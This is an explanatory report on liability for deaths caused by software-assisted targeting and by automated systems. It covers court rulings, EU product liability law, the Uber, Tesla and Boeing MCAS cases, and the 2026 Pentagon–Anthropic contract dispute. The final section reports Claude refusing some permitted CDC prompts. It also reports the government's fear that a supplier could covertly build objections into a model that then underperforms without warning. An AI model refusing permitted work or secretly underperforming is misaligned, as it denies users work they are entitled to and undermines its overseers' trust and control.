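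The companies did not share the government's immunity, but the Ninth Circuit still blocked the claims against them. It reasoned that the combat exception exists partly because nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people the armed forces direct force against. If the Navy owed the passengers no such duty, its suppliers owed them none either, and making the suppliers pay would create the duty that Congress had ruled out.

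The court gave three reasons for keeping tort law out of combat, and two of them do not fit a software company well. The court said Congress did not want the threat of lawsuits to make troops too cautious in battle, but an engineer who tests a detector two years before a war can be cautious without endangering anyone. It also said few Americans would want to punish service members for what they did to save their own lives, but the engineer's life was never at risk. The third reason applies to companies as much as to crews. War injures countless innocent people, and the court thought it made little sense to compensate only those whose injuries came from negligence.

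The Ninth Circuit never had to decide whether Aegis was defective. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), the mistake lay with the crew and not the radars, so the families might have lost on that point. They would have had to show that the system's design made such an error likely.

The families of the Minab children could point to differences between the two cases, including that a school stays in one place. The court relied on the facts that the airliner had taken off from an airport that the Iranian military also used, had flown close to the fighting, and had not made its civilian status known to the ship. But the judges also said that it was irrelevant whether a target "performs the function we believe it does". If other courts followed that reasoning, a suit against Palantir would probably end before anyone examined how Maven worked.

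### What changed in 2026

Two rulings by the Supreme Court in 2026 altered the position of contractors, one against them and one in their favour.

The first concerned Winston Hencely, an American soldier who was 20 when he confronted a suicide bomber at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan in 2016. The explosion killed five people and left Hencely with a fractured skull and brain injuries. The bomber worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor. The Army concluded that Fluor was primarily responsible because it had failed to supervise him and had let him borrow tools he didn't need for his job, which he used to build the bomb. Lower courts still rejected Hencely's claim, holding that federal law bars every state-law tort claim against a contractor working under military command in combat activities, even if the contractor disobeyed the military's instructions.

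In April, the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) overturned this rule by six votes to three. Justice Thomas wrote that Boyle's case protects a contractor that did what the government told it to do. The government had told Fluor to hire Afghans but had not told it to leave them unsupervised. He added that even if the military's interest in its battlefield decisions can displace state law, it does so only when the conduct at issue can reasonably count as the military's own. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that the ruling also overrides the tests used by other appeals courts, including the one in Washington, D.C. That court had used its test in 2009 to reject state-law claims by Iraqis over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison.

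A software company can therefore no longer escape a suit merely because the military used its product in a war. Suppose the detector falls short of its specification, or the company hides a bad test result, and the software then labels an American truck as an enemy launcher. The soldiers in the truck, or their relatives, would have a plausible claim against the company.

The ruling's effect on a suit by a foreign family is less clear. The family could argue that nobody in the armed forces decided to hide the test result, so their suit concerns only the company's own conduct. The company would answer that the military decided on the strike, and that the claims over Iran Air 655 failed for a different reason, which was that no duty of care was owed to a target. The family's argument is reasonable, since the duty not to hide a test result does not restrict how anyone fights. But Hencely did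 not need to make it, because he was injured on his own side's base. To rule for the family, a court would have to go further than the Supreme Court has and hold that a company owes a duty of care to people whom the military attacks.

Justice Alito's dissent describes the problems that such a case would bring. Fluor planned to blame the military, which was immune and would not be there to defend itself, and might question commanders about their decisions. If a jury found both at fault, Fluor might have to pay all the compensation. An American judge might also have to work out the law of the place where the injury happened, which would be the Afghan law of 2016 in Hencely's case and could be Iranian law for Minab. Thomas replied that American courts have long applied foreign law, and that Congress can protect contractors by statute, as it has done for companies that run atomic weapons tests.

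The other ruling concerned the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which allows foreigners to bring certain claims for violations of international law in American federal courts. In 2008, three Iraqis who had been imprisoned at Abu Ghraib sued CACI, a company whose staff worked at the prison. In 2024, a jury found that CACI had conspired in torture and in cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. It awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case*. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict in March 2026. Koesters and Lemons, writing after that decision, thought that the same theory might be used against companies that supply AI for targeting.

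In June 2026, the Supreme Court closed this route in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. The plaintiffs said that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that let the Chinese government find and arrest them for their religious beliefs, so its alleged role closely resembles that of a supplier of targeting software. The Court held that judges may not create new rights to sue under the 1789 statute, leaving room only for a few wrongs that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century, such as piracy. It also held that the separate American law on torture victims doesn't cover those who merely assist a torturer.

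CACI's opponents then argued that the company had behaved like pirates, but on 28 August the Fourth Circuit applied the new ruling to the verdict in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Inc* (2026). It ordered the case dismissed, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). On 30 November the three men asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026). They had lost their claims under ordinary state law years before the ruling for Hencely made such claims easier to bring.

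Victims in American courts now have to rely mainly on ordinary tort law, and their chances of winning depend on who was hurt and what the company did.

| Claim | Main obstacle | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| American soldier; the company hid a bad test result | Proof | Fair, after Hencely's case |
| American soldier; officials knowingly approved the feature | The contractor defence | Poor |
| Foreign family; the detector was defective | No duty of care towards a target | Poor, unless courts extend Hencely's case |
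| Foreign family; the company aided a war crime | The Cisco ruling | Almost none |

Secrecy can defeat any of these claims. After Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987 and killed 37 sailors, a sailor's relative sued the makers of the ship's defences. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, and in 1991 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit because a trial would have required those secrets. A family that wanted to prove which module mislabelled a truck would need the targeting logs, which are at least as sensitive.

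### Europe's new directive

The European Union has made claims against software companies easier. Its Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 expressly treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity. A company that builds such free software into something it sells is still liable for the resulting product. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write its rules into national law.

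Claimants do not have to prove fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider how it may behave alongside other products and whether it can keep learning. The maker of a defective component is liable together with the manufacturer of the finished product, and the victim can recover the whole sum from either. The component maker has a defence if the defect results from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. In the case of the two modules with a shared blind spot, the integrator would probably pay, as under the American rule.

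The directive also eases the burden of proof. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant shows that this is likely. The tanker family would have to show that the detector probably mislabelled the truck and that this probably led to the strike, but they might not need to explain how the neural network went wrong.

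The directive does not exempt military products, whereas the EU's AI Act excludes systems supplied exclusively for military purposes. A detector that a French company sells to the German army is therefore probably covered by the directive. Software that an army writes for its own use probably isn't, since no company supplied it. In a case about a detector, judges would have to decide how much safety a civilian is entitled to expect from equipment that helps people kill. It would be sensible to expect a detector built to tell launchers from other trucks to do that about as well as current technology allows, but no court has ruled on the question. The disclosure rules apply only to the parties to the lawsuit, so they may not cover an army that holds the log of the strike.

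Any injured person can claim under the directive, wherever they live, and a European company can generally be sued in the country where it is based. It is less certain that the court would apply the new rules to a foreign family's claim. Under the EU's rules for choosing between national laws, the court applies the law of the victim's home country if the product was on sale there. Otherwise it applies the law of the country where the buyer acquired the product, and failing that the law of the place of the harm, on the same condition. If the German army bought a detector, German law would probably apply, although these rules were written for customers and don't fit bystanders well. The directive doesn't help the families in Minab, where American forces used software that American companies had supplied before the cut-off date.

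### Paying without fault

Some scholars would not require victims to prove a defect. Rebecca Crootof's proposal for war torts would make states pay even for lawful harm. It began in 2016 with autonomous weapons, which she compared to dangerous industries whose operators must pay for accidents even when nobody was careless. In 2022 she extended it to all armed conflict. Courts would still try people for war crimes.

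This kind of rule has a precedent between states. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, regardless of fault. When a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million.

*War Torts, Autonomous Weapon Systems, and Liability*, a note in the *Cardozo Law Review*, proposes limited strict liability for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, combined with a standard for how engineers design them. It counts a machine as semi-autonomous if a human can operate or override it, so the proposal could cover some chains in which an officer approves each strike.

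One objection is that liability would drive suppliers away or raise their prices. Justice Alito made this point against Hencely's suit, arguing that contractors would have to weigh battlefield needs against what a jury might think years later. Five days after the ruling in that case, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were likely to reconsider how they handle risk and price their contracts. The danger is greatest for small firms. A five-person company that makes a detector could not insure itself against every strike an army might launch with it, so the armed forces could lose a careful supplier.

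Crootof's version avoids most of this problem because the state pays. The sums need not be large by military standards. The United States paid the Iranian families of Flight 655 about $250,000 for each victim. At that rate, compensation for the more than 160 people killed at Minab would total roughly $40 million, slightly less than the jury awarded to three men against CACI. A government that wanted companies to remain liable could still promise to cover their losses, as American law already allows the Pentagon to do for unusually hazardous work.

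The other objection is that judges would end up reviewing military decisions. It applies more to negligence claims than to strict liability. To show negligence, a family has to examine how the military tested the software, who saw the warnings and why nobody sent the second drone. Under strict liability, a tribunal would need to know only whose missile it was and whether the dead were civilians. Their civilian status can still be disputed, as it was for the men in the van at Barisha, and a government that wanted to avoid paying could insist that the dead were fighters.

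But if the state pays for everything, the manager's decision to cut the testing short costs his company nothing. A government could correct this by recovering its money from suppliers that misled it. Koesters and Lemons warn that companies already face this risk under the False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government, if they make false statements about a model's accuracy or the human controls on it. The act lets an insider sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The tester who asked for two more weeks could sue under the act if his company had certified that the tests were complete.

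## How was responsibility divided in civil accidents with the same structure?

Chains of software and people also cause deaths in peacetime, when much more of the evidence becomes public. A self-driving car, for example, has modules that detect, label and track objects, a program that decides how to steer and brake, and often a person who is supposed to step in. In three cases, involving an Uber test car, a Tesla and the Boeing 737 MAX, investigations or court proceedings showed what went wrong and who was held responsible.

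### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Street lamps lit the road, but there was no crosswalk. The car was travelling at 44 mph, just under the speed limit, with one safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel.

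The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. From then on, the software kept changing how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and the left lane |
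| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object and did not use her earlier positions. It could not calculate her speed without them, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If a label lasted for a moment, the software predicted the normal movement for that type of object, which for vehicles and bicycles meant following their lane. Its predictions therefore alternated between standing still and moving alongside the car. It never predicted that she would cross in front of the car, although she had been walking across the road the whole time and the sensors had recorded her positions.

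Uber's engineers had not programmed the software to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, so recognising her as a pedestrian would have helped only if the software had kept that label. Uber did train its safety drivers to expect such crossings.

The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, the car could not have avoided Herzberg without exceeding the limits Uber had set on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. The engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to, so in such an emergency the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and the driver had a chance to take over. It did not alert the driver when that second began. After the second, the software was designed to brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision completely. It was too late for that, so the software sounded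 an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber had it switch off whenever the driving software was on. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movements. With the braking system on, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to settle which system had priority, so it could have solved the problem beforehand.

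The driver, Vasquez, was the last safeguard. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 23 times in the last three minutes, and again from six seconds to one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Uber's software, the disabled Volvo system and the driver would all score highly on the causal measures discussed earlier, since each could probably have prevented the death alone.

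### Who answered for Elaine Herzberg's death

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within eleven days. The family's lawyer did not reveal the terms (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). The quick settlement presumably suited the family, but it also meant that no jury decided how much of the fault was Uber's.

The local prosecutor's office, in Maricopa County, had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 the other county's attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). Her one-page letter gave no reasons and came eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. The case then went back to Maricopa County, because the conflict had existed only while Uber might be charged.

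Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* quotes the prosecutor telling the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

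The plea did not settle whether she had been watching a television show or looking at work messages. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat, and that she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone. If so, her employer's software helped distract her. She had told NTSB investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted that.

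The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of drivers and its failure to guard against their complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's loose supervision of testing. The NTSB had strong evidence against Uber. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company had found 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones and had dismissed nine of them. In the autumn of 2017 it removed the second person from its cars, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointing at the drivers but rarely checked the footage.

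So Uber's managers knew that drivers used their phones, and they removed the colleague who might have noticed. Vasquez still deserves much of the blame, because unlike the Israeli officers, who had 20 seconds per name, she had a clear view of the road and the power to stop the car. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly. Research on automation consistently finds that the more reliable a system is, the less carefully people monitor it, and Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

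Arizona's criminal law also covers less culpable states of mind than the Rome Statute does. Endangerment requires recklessness, and negligent homicide requires only that the accused failed to notice a serious risk and that this failure was a gross departure from what a reasonable person would do.

### How a jury turned 33% into $243 million

A year after Herzberg's death, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida wrote in a pre-trial order that his car hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend,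 Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

McGee received a citation for careless driving and settled with the victims, according to Singleton Schreiber, a law firm that represented them against Tesla. Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible, and that he had overridden Autopilot's speed control by keeping his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*, jurors blamed the technology for enabling McGee to take his eyes off the road and for not warning him that the road was ending.

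The law firm Hanson Bridgett puts the full compensation at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Under Florida law, a defendant generally pays only its own share of the fault. Tesla therefore owed 33% of each sum, about $19.5 million and $23.1 million, or $42.6 million in total. The plaintiffs cannot collect McGee's $86.4 million share from Tesla. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, the driver's carelessness would not reduce what the maker owed to the people he hit.

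The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone. This sum was for Tesla's conduct alone, so Tesla's 33% share of responsibility did not reduce it. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence more than supported it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

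Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. In a July brief supporting Tesla, the Chamber and other business groups argue that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation. In a motion after the trial, Tesla had argued that Florida law allowed no punitive damages in this case and that the US Constitution limited them to the amount of compensation Tesla itself owed.

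| If the appeals court | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| upholds the verdict | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| limits them to the amount of Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| removes them | $42.6 million | 0 | $42.6 million |
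| rules for Tesla | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The jury's percentages also matter for the cap. A cap of three times the full $129 million would be $387 million, which would not reduce the award. The cap reduces the award only if the court counts Tesla's share alone.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla should pay no punitive damages when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. But the 33% compares Tesla's fault with McGee's, while punitive damages depend on how bad Tesla's own conduct was. A company can behave very badly towards the public even if a careless driver is more to blame for a particular crash. Tesla's better argument is that its conduct was not bad enough, since it told drivers to stay attentive. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had oversold what Autopilot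 could do. Anyone who sells targeting software with confident claims in the brochure and cautions in the manual might face the same argument.

The jury did not have to explain why it chose 33%, and another jury might have said 20% or 50%. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) said the award might not survive the appeal, but took the verdict as a warning that blaming the driver may no longer persuade juries.

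The plaintiffs also had trouble getting the car's logs. According to the Washington Post, Tesla said that it did not have important data from the crash, but a hacker hired by the plaintiffs recovered it from a chip in the wrecked car. Tesla later acknowledged that the data had been on its own servers all along. The plaintiffs needed the hacker even though they had the physical evidence and a judge who could hear their complaints about the missing data.

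### One sensor on the 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, and in March 2019 one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed near Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. Both aircraft had a control program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. In both accidents the sensor in use gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

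Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know that it existed. The Ethiopian crew had only the instructions that Boeing issued after the first crash. Boeing had also extended MCAS to work at low speeds, but its pilots misled the regulator's officials who decided what airline crews needed to learn about that change. An Article 36 reviewer who approves a targeting module and never hears about a later update would be in a similar position to those officials.

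Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including a badly calibrated sensor from a repair shop in Florida and mistakes in Lion Air's maintenance. Boeing nevertheless bore most of the liability. In 2021 it accepted responsibility for compensating the families of the people killed in Ethiopia. It also agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the regulator, including $500 million for the relatives of the dead. The government later accused Boeing of breaking the agreement but then asked a judge to dismiss the charge, which he did in November 2025. Prosecutors charged only one individual, Boeing's former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

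Like Vasquez and McGee, the pilots were the last people in the chain, but the manufacturer bore far more of the liability in this case. The drivers knew what they were supposed to watch for, whereas Boeing had withheld the information the pilots needed to correct the program. This fits the earlier conclusion about warnings and human approval.

### What investigators and courts had

Responsibility was divided unevenly in all three cases. No manager went to prison, and the only person convicted was a safety driver. But anyone can find out what Uber's software did to within a tenth of a second, while nobody outside the US government knows whether the officer who approved the strike on the Minab school saw how old the file was.

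The NTSB could establish these facts because it is independent of the company and the road authorities. Uber supplied the data from the whole trip and replayed the sensor records for the investigators. Volvo, Uber and Arizona's transport department took part in the investigation, but the NTSB still criticised Uber and the department by name. It published its findings 20 months after the crash. By contrast, an American general investigated Minab for the armed forces, and his report remains secret. The UN fact-finding mission was independent, but it had no access to the records inside the American chain.

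The NTSB also investigates without determining fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. This gives a company less reason to hide a mistake from investigators. But victims must prove their case with other evidence, and the public may still take a finding of "probable cause" as a verdict.

Armed forces already accept similar investigations when their own people die. After a serious aircraft crash, the US Air Force runs a confidential safety investigation, which it does not use to punish anyone, and usually a second investigation that produces a public report. In the Netherlands, the independent Dutch Safety Board investigated a mortar accident that killed two Dutch soldiers in Mali, and the defence minister resigned after its report in 2017. An independent commission also examined a 2015 Dutch air strike on Hawija, in Iraq, that killed at least 70 civilians.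 Its report, published in 2025, criticised the Dutch for relying too heavily on their allies' intelligence. These examples weaken the objection that secrecy makes independent investigation impossible. Investigators with security clearance could read the logs of a strike and publish the causes without the technical details. An account of how Minab's entry went uncorrected would do little to help an enemy.

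Courts also had power over the makers. Judge Bloom's court could make Tesla defend its design before a jury, and the threat of a trial gave Uber a reason to settle. The suits over Iran Air 655 never reached trial.

The last difference is that drivers and carmakers owe a duty of care to everyone near the road, including people who break traffic rules. Herzberg was crossing where signs prohibited it, with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and Uber still had reason to pay her family. The schoolchildren in Minab had broken no rule, but under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the companies behind the targeting software would owe them no duty of care because the children were inside a target.

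### Where the comparison fails

A pedestrian's death shows that something went wrong, because cars are not supposed to hit anyone. Military strikes are often meant to kill people, and the law of war permits some attacks that the commander expects will also kill civilians. Investigators of a strike therefore have to decide whether a death was wrongful as well as what caused it. Governments also cannot simply copy the rules that compensate road victims, because they would first have to decide whether to pay for lawful killings, as war torts would require.

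Uncertainty also has different consequences in driving and targeting. When Uber's software could not reliably identify Herzberg, the car kept going, and its engineers had to weigh the danger of not braking against the danger of braking suddenly for nothing. A targeting chain that cannot reliably identify a truck can usually hold fire, and the family in the tanker will live. A real launcher may then escape and fire, which can do great harm, but waiting is seldom so dangerous when the target is a building. Air defence is closer to driving, because a Patriot crew that waits too long may die.

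Road tests also predict a system's performance more reliably than tests for a battlefield do. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and pedestrians do not try to fool the perception software. An army may use its software somewhere it was never tested, against people trying to deceive it. Some errors that would be inexcusable in a car company are therefore harder to avoid in war, though this does not excuse a missing connection between two databases.

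An independent safety board would therefore work best for strikes that hit something the commander didn't mean to hit. In the tanker case, it could trace the wrong label to the training pictures and the shortened tests, and publish its findings so that other units could check their own detectors. If the truck had been a launcher with a family living next to it, the board could report how many deaths the officer expected and whether the estimate was sound. Someone other than the board would have to make the legal judgement of whether those deaths were excessive.

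## Can a supplier control how its component is used?

The supplier and the armed forces usually divide some of the responsibility between themselves in a contract, long before anyone is killed and investigators and courts divide it. In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the language model Claude, tested how far a supplier's terms still count once the armed forces have its product.

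### What contracts settle in advance

Suppose the maker of the truck detector knows that it performs badly after dark. The maker could put a *use restriction* in the contract that forbids using the detector at night. An army that ignores the restriction breaks the contract, and the maker can then end it or claim damages if it finds out.

A *warranty* is a promise about the product, such as the detector's 2% limit on wrong flags. It covers only what the parties thought to measure, and they set that limit without mentioning tankers.

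Commercial customers often give AI companies an *indemnity*, a promise to cover claims arising from the customers' misuse. US federal agencies generally can't do this, because the law forbids them to take on open-ended debts that Congress hasn't funded. A special power lets them give indemnities for unusually hazardous work.

An *audit right* lets one party inspect the other's records. In defence contracts it usually lets the government inspect the company. A company that wanted to check how an army used its detector would need staff with security clearances and the army's permission to read the targeting logs.

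All these terms bind only the people who agreed to them, so the family in the tanker cannot enforce the ban on night use. An indemnity would change who pays the family without changing who cut the testing short.

### What a supplier sees on a classified network

Anthropic's lawsuits made unusually detailed information about such an arrangement public. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms since March 2025.

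Anthropic limits its commercial model by training it to behave as intended, running software that detects and sometimes blocks harmful activity, and requiring users to accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the monitoring software only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores, and it can't alter or shut down a model it has delivered. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new model before anyone uses it. The court called the usage policy for military work "a purely contractual limit".

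Training can limit how a model is used even after delivery, because its effects stay in the model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But training is a crude way to control a kill chain, because a request to summarise a file on a building looks the same whether or not anyone will check the summary.

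### From a contract to a blacklist

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January, Hegseth's AI strategy made "any lawful use" a standard term for the department's AI contracts.

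Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February 2026 and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The war against Iran began a day later, while Claude was still running inside Maven.

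The formal designation followed on 3 March, under laws meant to keep saboteurs out of government systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had written the risk assessment. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

OpenAI, meanwhile, had made its own deal with the Pentagon. Under the terms OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon may not intentionally use them for domestic surveillance of Americans, a condition the two sides spelled out after the first announcement. OpenAI also said it would provide the models only through the cloud, keep its own safety software running, and have employees with security clearances involved.

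OpenAI said the Pentagon could not loosen the contract's limits by rewriting its policies, because the contract refers to the policies in force when OpenAI signed. But those policies include the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which regulates autonomous weapons without banning them, so OpenAI's weapons clause forbids less than Anthropic's did. Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. OpenAI's employees with security clearances might nonetheless learn more about how the military uses a model than Anthropic could, which would give OpenAI at least a chance to report problems.

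### Two courts and two designations

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which is the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

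Her ruling left the other designation standing (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026, *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*). That designation rests on a 2018 procurement law that covers manipulation by any person, so it applies more easily to an American company with no hostile motive. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld it two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work.

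On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because that court has overturned similar rulings. Congress was also discussing a defence bill in July that would bar the Pentagon from designating an American company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

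Neither court held that the Pentagon must buy a model whose limits it dislikes, and Anthropic didn't ask for such a ruling. The courts disagreed about whether the government may also shut a supplier out of other companies' defence work. If it may, a small supplier with mostly military customers could hardly insist on any restriction without risking most of its business.

### Who should set the limits?

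The government's first argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but nobody elected Amodei. A chain such as Maven contains components from many companies, and if each wrote its own rules of war, a commander would need to know them all before using the system.

A supplier's veto would also be dangerous in a battle. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide would not have time for that call. The government also argued that a supplier with strong moral objections might build them into its next model without telling anyone. Tests might miss this, and the module could then underperform without warning, causing the deaths of people it was supposed to protect.

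Anthropic argues that limiting how its product is used does not mean claiming the right to run the war. A crane maker can set a maximum load without running the building site. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". The company considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. The law may permit a use that a competent engineer would refuse to approve. Amodei also said that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers.

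The crane comparison supports the limit on autonomous weapons better than the limit on surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But it also argued that existing law had not been written with AI in mind, which is a view about what the law should be. Elected officials have a stronger claim than a company to settle that question, though a company can still decline to take part, as a person can.

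The government's strongest argument is its point about private rulebooks. Its fear of sabotage is weaker, since Judge Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company after calling it hostile. A contract could meet both sides' main concerns by tying each limit to performance. For example, it might forbid a use until the model passed a joint test, with the pass mark and the testers named in advance. The company's knowledge would then shape the limit, and nobody would have to call the company during a battle.

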